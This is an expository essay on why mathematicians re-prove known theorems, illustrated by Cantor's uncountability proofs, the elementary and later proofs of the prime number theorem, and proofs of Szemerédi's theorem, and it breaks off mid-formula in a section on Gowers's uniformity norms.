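# How simpler and restated proofs drive progress in theoretical research

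## What it means to prove a known theorem again

Re-proving means giving a new proof of an already proved statement. Mathematicians have done it since antiquity, and theoretical computer scientists do it too. Some theorems have many proofs. *Euclid's theorem on the infinitude of primes* (Meštrović, 2012) collects 183 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, a fact Euclid proved around 300 BC. His proof had already established the theorem, so the later ones had to be useful in some other way, if they were useful at all. What a new proof adds is a practical question for anyone with limited research time, in alignment theory (mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue intended goals) as much as in number theory.

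A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. It becomes a theorem once someone proves it. A lemma is a theorem used mainly as a step towards another theorem. For a logician, a formal proof is a finite sequence of formulas ending in the theorem, where each formula is an axiom, a hypothesis, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier formulas. The proofs in journals are less formal. In *Why Prove it Again?*, a book-length study of alternative proofs, Dawson (2015) takes a proof to be an informal argument that aims to convince some audience that a statement is true, ideally explains why it is true, and wins acceptance from mathematicians at large. This informal sense is more useful here because, in the formal sense, changing a single line makes a different proof.

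Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows how short an informal proof can be. Suppose a finite list contained every prime. The product of all the primes on the list, plus 1, leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of them, so any prime that divides this number is missing from the list.

### Three kinds of new proof

A *simplification* keeps the main idea of the old proof but needs fewer steps, fewer assumptions or less background. In 1879, for example, Georg Cantor reworked his 1874 proof about the real numbers, reducing the number of cases from three to two.

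A *proof by another method* uses a different main idea from earlier proofs, often one from another branch of mathematics. In 1955, while still in college, Hillel Furstenberg used topology, the study of shape and continuity, to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

A *re-presentation* restates the same argument in new definitions or notation and claims no new theorem. For example, one can add up 1 + 2 + … + n by writing the numbers forwards and backwards and adding the columns. Fitting two identical staircases of blocks into an n by (n + 1) rectangle shows the same argument as a picture.

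As a working test, Dawson counts two proofs as different if they use different concepts or tactics, and he admits that the verdict is a matter of degree and partly subjective. When a new proof drops an assumption, it can also be unclear whether the theorem is still the same. Édouard Goursat proved Cauchy's theorem, a central result about integrals of complex functions, without a hypothesis that Cauchy had needed. Logically, this could be either a better proof of the same theorem or a proof of a stronger one. Dawson considers it a better proof, but a hiring committee counting new results might well consider it a stronger theorem.

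### Cantor's two proofs

Cantor showed that no list, even an infinitely long one, can contain all the real numbers (the points on the number line, including √2 and π). This was a surprise because an infinite list can contain all the whole numbers and fractions. *The Uncountability of the Unit Interval* (2012) counts three published proofs by Cantor himself, of which the 1874 and 1891 proofs are the two to compare.

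The 1874 proof uses nested intervals. It starts with any list of real numbers and any interval. The first two numbers on the list that lie inside the interval become the endpoints of a smaller interval, the next two that lie strictly inside that one become the endpoints of a third, and so on. If the process stops, at most one number from the list lies strictly inside the last interval, and every other point inside it is missing from the list. If the process never stops, the left endpoints increase and the right endpoints decrease, and because the number line has no gaps, at least one point lies between them, inside every interval. Each number on the list drops out of the intervals at some stage, so that point is not on the list.

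An example is the list of fractions between 0 and 1 that begins 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4. The first interval runs from 1/3 to 1/2, the second from 2/5 to 3/7, and the third from 7/17 to 5/12. The intervals close in on √2 − 1, about 0.4142, which is not a fraction.

Cantor's 1874 paper highlighted a new proof of an old result. He used his method to show that every interval contains transcendental numbers, which are numbers that solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Joseph Liouville had already proved this in 1844. Lipton (2009) writes in *Cantor's Non-Diagonal Proof* that Cantor kept his main discovery out of the title because he feared opposition, notably from Leopold Kronecker.

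Cantor's second proof, published in 1891 in *On an elementary question in set theory*, uses infinite sequences of two symbols, here 0 and 1, instead of the number line. Suppose we have a list of such sequences. The table below shows the first five places of the first five entries, with the diagonal in bold.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
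| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Sequence 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| New sequence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We build the new sequence by reading down the diagonal and flipping each symbol. It differs from sequence 1 at position 1, from sequence 2 at position 2, and from sequence n at position n. So it is not on the list, and no list can be complete. To get back to real numbers, we read each sequence as the decimal digits of a number, such as 0.10100…; different sequences give different numbers.

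The same argument works when the rows aren't numbered 1, 2, 3. Let L be any set, and let M be the collection of all ways of assigning 0 or 1 to every member of L. M is at least as large as L, since for each member of L there is an assignment that gives 1 to that member alone. Suppose we could pair off the members of L with the assignments in M, leaving none over. We could then define a new assignment g that gives each member x the opposite of what x receives from the assignment paired with x. As in the table, this flip makes g differ from every assignment in the pairing, so no such pairing exists. M is therefore strictly larger than L, and repeating the step gives larger and larger infinities without end.

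Others later used the flip on questions that were not about size. In 1931 Kurt Gödel used a version of it to construct a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when it has no proof in a given formal system. In 1936 Alan Turing used it to show that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. In a table with programs as rows and their texts as columns, each entry can record whether the row's program stops on the column's text. If a program could decide this in every case, another program could use it to stop on a given text exactly when the program with that text runs forever when given its own text. This new program would have to be one of the rows, but it would differ from every row at that row's diagonal entry.

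Opinions differ on whether the 1874 proof could have supplied all this. Lipton says the earlier proof "does not seem to generalize", and stresses that the diagonal argument works for any set while the interval argument works only for the reals. Several of his readers replied in the comments that the two arguments are the same, because fixing the first few digits of a number confines it to a small interval. *Set Theory Jottings 2. Cantor's Paradise* (2024) reports John Stillwell's similar view that the diagonal is already hidden in the 1874 proof. The readers are right that one can translate between the proofs once both are known. But the interval proof uses the order of the number line and its lack of gaps, and an arbitrary set L has neither. Cantor himself took seventeen years to see that those features were unnecessary.

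Cantor's diagonal proof of 1891 shows that there is an endless supply of larger infinities, which his 1874 proof does not. But he had already established this in 1883 by quite different techniques, as he points out in the 1891 paper. The 1874 proof also remained useful. One of Lipton's readers notes that Errett Bishop preferred that proof, which uses intervals, in his book on constructive analysis, where decimal expansions cause technical trouble.

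### Why mathematicians do it

On the traditional view, a proof serves to guarantee that a theorem is true. Avigad (2006), in *Mathematical Method and Proof*, objects that this view does not explain why mathematicians so often consider a new proof of an old theorem important. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, retell a 1999 thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav that makes a similar point. Rav imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought such an oracle would ruin mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

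Dawson gives the fullest list of motives. People re-prove theorems to correct errors or fill gaps, to remove unnecessary or controversial assumptions, to make a theorem apply more widely, and to make an argument clearer. Some want purity, meaning a proof that uses only notions already present in the statement. Dutilh Novaes (2013), in *Re-proving theorems, and the trouble with incorrect proofs of true statements*, gives the example of Colin McLarty, who wants a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is only about numbers, without the heavy machinery of Andrew Wiles's proof. Others want to show what a method can do. Students re-prove theorems to learn, and some people do not know that a proof exists or want their own after seeing a rival's. Dawson compares this with mountaineers who climb a known peak by a new route. Several independent proofs also increase confidence in the theorem and the mathematics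 around it, because an error in one leaves the others intact.

Most of these motives would still apply even if no re-proof ever led to a new theorem. The exception is wider validity, which yields new results directly. Clarity can lead to them indirectly, as one of Dutilh Novaes's examples suggests. Stephen Smale proved that a sphere can turn inside out by passing through itself without creasing, but his proof did not show what this would look like. Bernard Morin's clay models showed the stages, and mathematicians now know several ways to do it.

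The geometer William Thurston made the best-known case for valuing this sort of work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had published an article that called for a clearer line between speculation and proof and used some of Thurston's work as an example. Thurston replied in 1994 with *On proof and progress in mathematics*, where he argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding, and that the emphasis on credit for theorems holds mathematics back.

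Thurston's evidence is two episodes from his own career. Early on, he proved several strong theorems about foliations (roughly, ways of dividing a space into layers) and wrote them up tersely, assuming background few readers had. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the subject, and advising each other to, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed that plenty of approachable questions remained. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he instead concentrated on explaining the concepts, sent lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish proofs of everything he could prove. Other mathematicians then found other proofs of his main theorem, and Thurston reports that these produced concepts of independent interest and led to further mathematics.

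Thurston's account is useful firsthand testimony but weak evidence, because the two fields differed in many ways besides his writing habits. He was also defending himself, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers who quote him often forget this. Better proofs of a special case also do not always lead to the general theorem. Thurston's main theorem covered only a special case of his conjecture. He doubted that extending the same argument would prove the full conjecture, and Grigori Perelman did eventually prove it by a different route in 2002–03.

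### The case for whoever gets there first

Credit for a theorem conventionally goes to the person who first proves it. In *Q&A: Why are Simpler Proofs Not Given Credit?*, Skycak explains that solving an open problem is generally much harder than finding a simpler solution to a solved one. If someone proved Fermat's Last Theorem in fewer pages than Wiles, the new proof would be better, but Wiles would keep the credit. Skycak still sees value in simpler proofs, because understanding the core of a problem better may help with other, unsolved problems.

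In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that the understanding Thurston described is what a teacher wants for students, enough to appreciate the subject but usually too little to develop it. They argued that research needs the written, detailed proof, which settles what is true and supplies techniques for other problems. Thurston had cited how quickly experts accepted Wiles's proof, but Jaffe and Quinn pointed out that its details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed in 1994, so Jaffe and Quinn had the stronger argument about the importance of details. However, their point about techniques also supports proving a theorem again, because a proof by another method supplies other techniques.

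New proofs of a known theorem may seldom be used, judging by the record for Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematicians Re-Prove What They Already Know* traces the origin of analytic number theory to Leonhard Euler's 1737 proof. Euler knew that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way, that sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/p), for each prime p. With finitely many primes the product would be finite, so there must be infinitely many. Euler's proof led to a whole field, but there are nearly 200 others. Andrew Granville, who has contributed two, asked himself whether such proofs are a curiosity or have some long-term importance, and answered, "I can't tell you." Histories include Euler's proof and leave out most of the rest, so an argument built on famous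 cases may overstate how often new proofs turn out to be useful.

### What "simple" means

Claims that a new proof is simpler are common and often hard to compare. Dawson separates three senses of "simpler": the proof is shorter, it requires less prior knowledge, or it involves less calculation and fewer cases. A proof might also be called simpler because it uses weaker assumptions or applies more generally. A new proof can be better than the old one in some of these respects and worse in others.

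A short proof can require a lot of background, as in William Gasarch's recent proof that there are infinitely many primes. Gasarch supposes that there are only finitely many and colours each whole number according to the remainders, on division by 3, of the exponents in its prime factorisation. This takes finitely many colours, so by a theorem of Issai Schur from 1916, there are two numbers of the same colour whose sum also has that colour. Numbers of the same colour are cubes multiplied by a common factor. Cancelling that factor leaves two cubes that add up to a third, which Euler showed to be impossible in 1770. The argument is about as long as Euclid's, but readers have to know Schur's theorem and a case of Fermat's Last Theorem to follow it, whereas Euclid's requires only multiplication.

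In one of Dawson's examples, a clearer proof is less general. The determinant is a number computed from a square table of numbers, called a matrix, and a basic theorem states that the determinant of a product of two matrices is the product of their determinants. One can prove this by direct calculation from the defining formula, which requires keeping track of many indices. A much clearer proof breaks a matrix down into elementary steps and then reverses them. Reversing the steps requires division, however, so this proof fails in some number systems where direct calculation works, such as arithmetic modulo 6, in which one cannot divide by 2. A third proof starts by redefining the determinant through a few of the properties it ought to have. The new definition makes the proof both clear and fully general, so a re-presentation that looks like mere tidying can accomplish more than that.

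A proof that uses less calculation can also give less information. David Hilbert's basis theorem replaced many complicated computations in algebra, including much of Paul Gordan's life's work, by proving that certain finite sets must exist without constructing them.

Hilbert believed that under given conditions every theorem has one simplest proof. For his 1900 list of problems, he drafted a twenty-fourth, which was to find criteria for the simplicity of proofs, but he never posed it in public. It was found in one of his notebooks in the mid-1990s. Mathematicians still judge simplicity informally.

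### Three questions to put to a new proof

"Simpler" can mean many things, and praise for a proof does not show that anyone used it. Three more specific questions therefore help in judging what a new proof contributed.

A new proof of a known theorem can be judged by what later work took from it. This should be something specific, such as a lemma, a definition, a better numerical bound or a technique. For example, Gödel and Turing took the diagonal argument from Cantor's second proof that the real numbers are uncountable.

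*Could the old proof have supplied the same thing?* This question is the hardest to answer, because it concerns a history that did not happen, and hindsight makes translating between proofs look easy. The best evidence that it could is someone deriving the later result from the old proof, preferably without having seen the new one. If nobody has done this, one can look for a feature of the old proof that prevents it, such as the way Cantor's intervals rely on the order of the number line.

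We can measure how long the new proof took to follow the old one, and how long the later result took to follow the new proof. Cantor's second proof came seventeen years after his first, and the results of Gödel and Turing that built on it came forty and forty-five years after that. A researcher who needs results within a decade would want to know whether such delays are typical.

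## The prime number theorem: an elementary proof and a forecast that failed

The prime number theorem describes how primes become rarer as numbers grow. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, the theorem states that the ratio of π(x) to x/ln x approaches 1 as x grows, where ln is the natural logarithm. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and x/ln x gives 72,382, about 8% too low. For one trillion, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Will Never Stop Proving the Prime Number Theorem*, the estimate is 36,191,206,825 and the true count is 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is still about 4% too low.

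When he was fifteen or sixteen, Carl Friedrich Gauss counted primes in blocks of a thousand and saw that their density near x is about 1/ln x. Adding up that density from 2 to x gives a better estimate, written Li(x). For one million it is about 78,627, which is 129 too many. The difference between π(x) and Li(x) is the error term, and a proof that bounds it tightly gives much more information than one that only shows the ratio tends to 1.

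For most of the nineteenth century, nobody could prove even that the ratio of π(x) to x/ln x tends to 1. Goldfeld recounts in *The Elementary Proof of the Prime Number Theorem* that Pafnuty Chebyshev used only the prime factors of factorials to show in 1852 that this ratio eventually stays between about 0.92 and 1.11. James Joseph Sylvester narrowed the bounds to 0.956 and 1.045 in 1892, but concluded that a full proof would probably have to wait for someone as far above Chebyshev as Chebyshev was above ordinary people. A full proof appeared four years later.

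### The proofs of 1896

Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin found their proofs independently, and both used the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. This function equals Euler's product over the primes with p^s in place of p, so it contains information about primes. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann had extended it to all complex numbers s except s = 1, where it is infinite.

The zeros of this function determine how irregular the primes are. If each prime p and each of its powers is counted with weight ln p, the total up to x is x, minus one term for each zero, plus minor corrections. A zero with real part β contributes an oscillating term whose size grows like x^β. If some zero had real part 1, its term would grow as fast as x, and the ratio in the theorem would keep oscillating instead of settling at 1. Euler's product rules out zeros with real part greater than 1. Hadamard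 and de la Vallée Poussin showed that there are also none with real part equal to 1, and that this is enough to prove the theorem.

The idea behind the first step is short. If the zeta function had a zero at 1 + it, the number p^(it), which always has absolute value 1, would have to be close to −1 for most primes p. Its square, p^(2it), would then be close to 1 for most primes, which would make the zeta function infinite at 1 + 2it. This is impossible because the function is infinite only at s = 1. Hadamard made this argument rigorous with the doubling formula for the cosine. Edmund Landau and Norbert Wiener later found simpler proofs that avoided much of Hadamard's theory but still used complex analysis, the study of functions of a complex variable.

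### Hardy's forecast

The theorem is only about whole numbers and logarithms, so some mathematicians wanted a proof without complex analysis. The English number theorist G. H. Hardy discussed the prospect in a 1921 lecture in Copenhagen on Goldbach's conjecture. In the printed text, *Goldbach's Theorem* (1922), he called a method elementary if it didn't use analytic functions, the kind that complex analysis studies. He warned that such a method could still be very ingenious and subtle.

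Hardy (1922) used the prime number theorem as an easier test case to argue that elementary methods would not settle Goldbach's conjecture. The theorem is roughly equivalent to the statement that the zeta function has no zeros on a certain line, so he thought a proof that did not fundamentally depend on the theory of functions "extraordinarily unlikely". He conceded that it is rash to say a theorem cannot be proved in a particular way. But if anyone found an elementary proof, he wrote, it would show that mathematicians were wrong about which theorems "lie deep", and they would have to throw out their books and rewrite the theory.

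The forecast had two parts, that nobody would find an elementary proof and that finding one would transform the subject.

### Selberg's formula and the proof of July 1948

In March 1948 the Norwegian mathematician Atle Selberg proved, by elementary means, what he called the fundamental formula:

Σ (ln p)² + Σ ln p · ln q = 2x ln x + O(x)

The first sum runs over primes p up to x, the second over pairs of primes whose product pq is at most x, and O(x) is an error of at most a constant times x. The formula gives the combined weight of the primes and the products of two primes, but not how much each contributes.

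Let θ(x) be the sum of ln p over the primes up to x. The prime number theorem is equivalent to θ(x)/x tending to 1. Let a and A be the lowest and highest values that this ratio keeps returning to as x grows. Rearranging Selberg's formula shows that θ(x)/x, plus a weighted average of the same ratio at the points x/p, is about 2. When the ratio at x is near A, the average is near 2 − A. The average cannot be below a, so a + A is at most 2. When the ratio at x is near a, the average is near 2 − a. The average cannot be above A, so a + A is at least 2, and therefore exactly 2. Selberg knew this by April and needed only to show that a and A are equal.

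Paul Erdős heard about the formula in July, after Paul Turán lectured on Selberg's work at Princeton. Within days he used it to prove that, for any δ > 0 and all large enough x, the interval from x to x(1 + δ) contains at least a fixed fraction of x/ln x primes. Selberg completed the proof of the prime number theorem two days later, on Sunday 18 July.

His argument starts at a point x where the ratio is near A. The average over the points x/p is then near a, its lowest possible value, so the ratio must be near a at x/p for most primes p. Selberg picks one such prime, q, and applies the same reasoning at x/q to show that the ratio is near A at x/(pq) for most p. Erdős's theorem guarantees enough primes in short intervals that some point y with a ratio near A has a point just above it with a ratio near a. Because θ never decreases, it cannot be about Ay at y and only about ay just above y unless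 a = A = 1.

Erdős wanted a joint paper on the whole proof, but Selberg insisted that each of them publish only what he had proved himself. They quarreled bitterly over credit and published separately in 1949, Selberg with a newer proof that did not need Erdős's theorem.

### What came of the elementary proof

Hardy's first forecast was wrong because he inferred from the equivalence that any proof must use analytic functions. An equivalence works in both directions, so the 1948 proof, with a short extra step, also shows that the zeta function has no zeros on the line.

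The second forecast did worse, because the proof was found and the existing books remained in use. Ernst Straus, who had attended Turán's lecture, later wrote that the proof had not produced the innovations many people expected and might turn out to be "a brilliant but somewhat incidental achievement". Selberg agreed in a 1998 letter to Goldfeld and added that he had not expected a revolution. Goldfeld judges that other methods give stronger forms of every result obtained from the elementary proof.

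One of Selberg's unpublished lectures illustrates this. Arne Beurling had studied systems of "generalised primes", which are real numbers whose products are called generalised integers. He proved that a prime number theorem holds in such a system if the count of generalised integers up to x differs from a multiple of x by at most a constant times x/(ln x)^α, for some α above 3/2. Selberg found an elementary proof, but he needed the difference to be smaller than x/(ln x)² in the limit. Beurling's theorem covers all the systems that Selberg's does and some that it doesn't.

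Quanta Magazine is more favourable, reporting that the elementary proofs encouraged mathematicians to try similar methods on harder questions. Its example is Helmut Maier's 1985 theorem that primes in certain short intervals are more irregular than expected. The proofs may well have encouraged mathematicians, but Maier's argument combines sieve estimates with a theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions that relies on complex analysis, and does not start from Selberg's formula.

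Selberg's sieve has a better claim than his elementary proof to have changed number theory. A sieve estimates how many numbers remain after one removes the multiples of small primes, and Selberg had devised a powerful new one. Chen Jingrun used it to prove that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. This is close to Goldbach's conjecture, and it came from a line of work that Hardy had considered too weak for the problem. Goldfeld assesses the sieve separately from the proof of the prime number theorem, which seems right, because the proof was not the main reason Selberg's elementary methods were so productive.

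The elementary proof did help with computer verification. When Jeremy Avigad and colleagues produced the first machine-checked proof of the prime number theorem in 2004, they followed Selberg's argument, partly because their proof assistant had little complex analysis in its library.

### Why complex analysis stayed

The methods differ most clearly in their error terms. The first elementary proof showed only that the ratio tends to 1. De la Vallée Poussin had shown in 1899 that π(x) differs from Li(x) by at most a constant times x/exp(c(ln x)^k), with k = 1/2 and c some positive constant. A larger k gives a tighter bound. Ivan Vinogradov and Nikolai Korobov raised k to just under 3/5 in 1958, again with complex analysis. Harold Diamond and John Steinig obtained an elementary bound of this kind in 1970, with k just under 1/7, so after two decades of work the elementary method still gave a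 much weaker bound than the one from 1899.

Complex analysis has an advantage here because each zero's real part determines the size of its wave, so proving that the zeros lie further to the left gives a smaller error. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros with real part between 0 and 1 have real part exactly 1/2. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is now a theorem. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

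It follows that π(x) differs from Li(x) by at most a constant times √x ln x, so roughly the first half of the digits of Li(x) are right. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld derived an explicit version from the hypothesis, which limits the difference to about 1.1 million when x is one trillion. Li(x) is actually off by about 38,000 there, while x/ln x is off by 1.4 billion. Apart from removing the logarithm, nobody can improve the bound much, because the zeros on the line produce waves of height about √x.

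The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis also uses complex analysis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how the arithmetic part of the proof gives a one-sided bound on a weighted sum over primes on long stretches of numbers. An integral transform then converts the sum into a function of a complex variable, and the bound rules out zeros with real part greater than 1/2.

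### Newman's short proof and Richter's by-product

Donald Newman published a much shorter analytic proof in 1980. Don Zagier wrote it up in a 1997 note, which McNamara (2020) describes in *A Dynamical Proof of the Prime Number Theorem* as perhaps the quickest proof there is. Newman still used the fact that the zeta function has no zeros on the line with real part 1, but he simplified the step from there to the primes. He used a single contour integral to show that the integral of (θ(x) − x)/x² from 1 to infinity converges. The theorem then follows easily. Suppose θ(x) were at least 1.1x for arbitrarily large x. Since θ never decreases, θ(t) would stay above t for every t between x and 1.1x. Each such interval would add at least the same positive amount to the integral, so the integral could not converge. A similar argument excludes values that are too low.

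Students can follow this proof after a first course in complex analysis, and its main effect has been on teaching. It succeeded as a simplification, although its conclusion is weaker than the one de la Vallée Poussin had in 1899 because it yields no error term.

In 2020 Redmond McNamara and Florian Richter independently found similar elementary proofs. McNamara's is easier to outline. Each number gets a score of +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of them, and 0 if the square of a prime divides it. Landau showed that the prime number theorem is equivalent to the average score tending to 0.

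For most primes p, the average score of the numbers up to N is nearly the same as the average over the multiples of p alone. Multiplying a number by p usually reverses its score, so the average up to N is about the negative of the average up to N/p. Multiplying by two primes, p₁ and p₂, usually reverses the score twice, so the average up to N is also about equal to the average up to N/(p₁p₂). If p is close to p₁p₂, those two shorter averages are nearly equal. The average up to N is then about equal to its own negative and must be near 0. McNamara finds suitable primes with Selberg's formula, reusing it after 72 years to prove the same theorem again.

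*A new elementary proof of the Prime Number Theorem* (Richter, 2020) compares primes with products of k primes, for large k, and does not need Selberg's formula. The only facts about primes it uses are rough bounds on how many lie in certain intervals, which require no ideas that Chebyshev lacked. The rest is mostly combinatorics. At least in hindsight, Sylvester was wrong about what was missing, since Chebyshev's estimates were enough but nobody knew how to combine them.

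Richter found the proof while working on a more general theorem, whereas people usually hope that a new proof will lead to new theorems. *Dynamical generalizations of the Prime Number Theorem* (Bergelson and Richter, 2020) proves a theorem about dynamical systems, which are spaces with a rule for moving points around, and the prime number theorem is one of its simplest cases. The paper also derives new statements about Ω(n), the number of prime factors of n counted with repetition. For example, for any polynomial Q, the fractional parts of Q(Ω(n)) spread evenly between 0 and 1 exactly when at least one coefficient other than the constant term is irrational.

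Bergelson and Richter admit that their approach gives no noteworthy error bounds. The central fact in Richter's paper, that shifting Ω(n) by 1 barely changes its overall distribution, can also be proved with the older analytic methods. It follows from a formula Selberg published in 1954 for how many numbers up to N have exactly k prime factors. Others have nevertheless started to build on Richter's proof. *A New Elementary Proof of Landau's Prime Ideal Theorem, and Associated Results* (2024) cites it and treats the corresponding theorem for number fields, which Landau first proved in 1903.

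## Szemerédi's theorem: several proofs and the road to patterns in the primes

Each of the main proofs of Szemerédi's theorem gave mathematicians a tool that they went on to use elsewhere, whereas new proofs of the prime number theorem led to few new theorems. Szemerédi's theorem is hardly a typical case, though, since Terence Tao chose it as his only case study in *What is good mathematics?* (2007).

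An arithmetic progression is a list of equally spaced numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. The density of a set up to N is the fraction of the whole numbers from 1 to N that belong to it. Szemerédi's theorem states that if a set's density up to N exceeds some fixed positive value for infinitely many N, the set contains arithmetic progressions of every finite length. Equivalently, for each length k, the largest subset of the whole numbers from 1 to N with no k-term progression has a density that tends to 0 as N grows.

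For example, the set {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10} contains eight of the first ten numbers and no four-term progression. Any nine of the ten must contain one, because removing a single number cannot break up both 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, 6, 7, 8. The largest possible fraction is therefore 80% for N = 10, and by the theorem it falls below any positive level, such as 1%, once N is large enough.

Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured Szemerédi's theorem in 1936, partly because they wanted to know whether the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. The theorem alone does not answer that question, because the density of the primes tends to 0.

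### Szemerédi's proof and the regularity lemma

Klaus Roth proved the three-term case in 1953 with Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves. He and others tried for years to extend the method to four terms. Endre Szemerédi returned to pure combinatorics, proving the four-term case in 1969 and the whole conjecture in 1975. His proof is so intricate that the paper includes a flowchart of its lemmas and definitions. *Finding arithmetic progressions in dense sets of integers* (Peluse, 2025) reproduces the flowchart.

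The first proof of Szemerédi's theorem produced the regularity lemma, which has since had many uses in graph theory and computer science. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by edges. The lemma states that one can divide the points of any large graph into a limited number of groups so that, between most pairs of groups, the edges look randomly placed. The limit depends on the accuracy required but not on the size of the graph.

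The weakness of Szemerédi's proof was its bounds. Roth had shown that a set of integers from 1 to N with no three-term progression has density at most a constant times 1/ln ln N. Szemerédi's argument gives only 1/log\* N, where log\* N is the number of times one must take logarithms before the result drops to 1. When N has nearly 20,000 digits, log\* N is only about 5.

### Furstenberg's translation

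Hillel Furstenberg, who as a student had used topology to prove that there are infinitely many primes, published a very different proof of Szemerédi's theorem in 1977. It uses ergodic theory, the study of systems that move points around while preserving probabilities.

1. Write the set A as an infinite row of 0s and 1s, with a 1 at position n exactly when n is in A.
2. Consider the space of all such rows, and let the shift T move every row one place to the left. Let E be the collection of rows that have a 1 at position 0. After n shifts, the row for A lies in E exactly when n is in A.
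3. Give each finite pattern of 0s and 1s a probability equal to its long-run frequency in the row for A. If the frequencies don't settle down, measure them only at a sequence of stopping points where they do and where the density of A stays positive. Shifting a long row by one place barely changes its frequencies, so T preserves these probabilities. The probability of E is the density of A.
4. Prove a recurrence theorem: for every k there is a gap d such that, with positive probability, a row lies in E at times 0, d, 2d, …, (k − 1)d.
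5. Translate back. Such a row has 1s at positions 0, d, …, (k − 1)d. A pattern with positive probability must occur somewhere in the row for A, say starting at n, so n, n + d, …, n + (k − 1)d all belong to A.

For k = 2, step 4 is easy. The events "in E at time 0", "in E at time 1" and so on all have the same positive probability, so if no two could happen together, their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Two of them must therefore overlap, and d is the gap between their times. For larger k, Furstenberg showed that any such system can be built in layers. Points in the lower layers move almost periodically, while the top layer mixes them as if at random. He then proved that recurrence still holds after each layer is added.

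The translation made it easier to look for other theorems. Steps 1 to 3 and step 5 hardly depend on the pattern, so a different recurrence theorem in step 4 gives a different result about dense sets. Ergodic theorists reached these four first:

- **Higher dimensions (1978).** Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved that a dense set of points in a grid of any dimension contains an enlarged copy of every finite pattern.
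- **Restricted gaps (1985).** They also showed that one can require d to be a sum of distinct members of any infinite sequence chosen in advance.
- **Words (1991).** Their density Hales–Jewett theorem is about long words over a finite alphabet. Any dense set of them contains all the words that come from filling the blanks of some template with the same letter. The template 1\_3\_, for example, gives 1131, 1232 and 1333. These are also a progression with gap 101, which hints at why this theorem implies Szemerédi's.
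- **Polynomial gaps (1996).** Vitaly Bergelson and Alexander Leibman found patterns such as x, x + d, x + d² in every dense set.

Szemerédi's methods could in principle have led to at least two of these results, but the elementary proofs took decades to find. The hypergraph proofs described below gave the higher-dimensional theorem about 25 years after the ergodic proof, and Polymath, an open online collaboration, published an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem in 2012. In 2007 Tao wrote that many results from the ergodic method still had no known elementary proof.

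The drawback is that Furstenberg's proof passes to an infinite limit in step 3 and so gives no bounds at all.

### Why Fourier analysis stops at three terms

Timothy Gowers returned to Roth's approach in the 1990s and found why it had stalled. Let A be a set containing a fraction α of the numbers from 0 to M − 1, arranged around a circle, with M odd. For each r from 1 to M − 1, the Fourier coefficient Â(r) is the sum of e^(−2πirx/M) over the members x of A, divided by M. It is large if multiplying every member of A by r bunches them together on one side of the circle.

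Now pick x and y at random. The chance that x, x + y and x + 2y all lie in A is exactly

α³ + Σ Â(r)² Â(−2r),

where the sum runs over r from 1 to M − 1. It has this simple form because x − 2(x + y) + (x + 2y) = 0, which makes every other combination of waves average out to zero. A random set would give about α³, and the sum is at most α times the largest |Â(r)|. If all the coefficients are much smaller than α², then A has about as many three-term progressions as a random set.

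If a large set A has no three-term progressions, it must therefore have a large Fourier coefficient, so A is denser on some long progression than it is overall. Roth repeated the argument inside that progression. The density rises each time but cannot exceed 1, so the process must stop, which can happen only when A contains a three-term progression.

With four terms there is a second identity, this time between squares:

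x² − 3(x + y)² + 3(x + 2y)² − (x + 3y)² = 0.

Peluse gives the example of the set B of numbers n for which the fractional part of √2n² is at most 1/1000. B has density 1/1000, and all its Fourier coefficients are tiny when the range is large, so it looks random by that test. A random set of this density would contain about one in 10¹² of all four-term progressions.

B contains far more four-term progressions. Suppose the first three terms of a progression lie in B, with fractional parts a, b and c. Multiplying the identity by √2 shows that the value for the fourth term is a − 3b + 3c, up to a whole number. This lies between −3/1000 and 4/1000, and a short calculation shows that it is between 0 and 1/1000 about 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random set. So B has about 300 times as many four-term progressions as its Fourier coefficients suggest. Roth's argument depends on small Fourier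 coefficients determining the number of progressions. The excess is harmless in itself, but it shows that they no longer do so for progressions of four terms.

### Gowers's uniformity norms

Gowers replaced the Fourier coefficients with a different measure of randomness. Let f(x) be 1 − α when x is in A and −α when it is not, so that f averages to zero. The simplest useful uniformity norm, called U², is the fourth root of the average of

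f(x) f(x + h) f(x + k) f(x + h + k)

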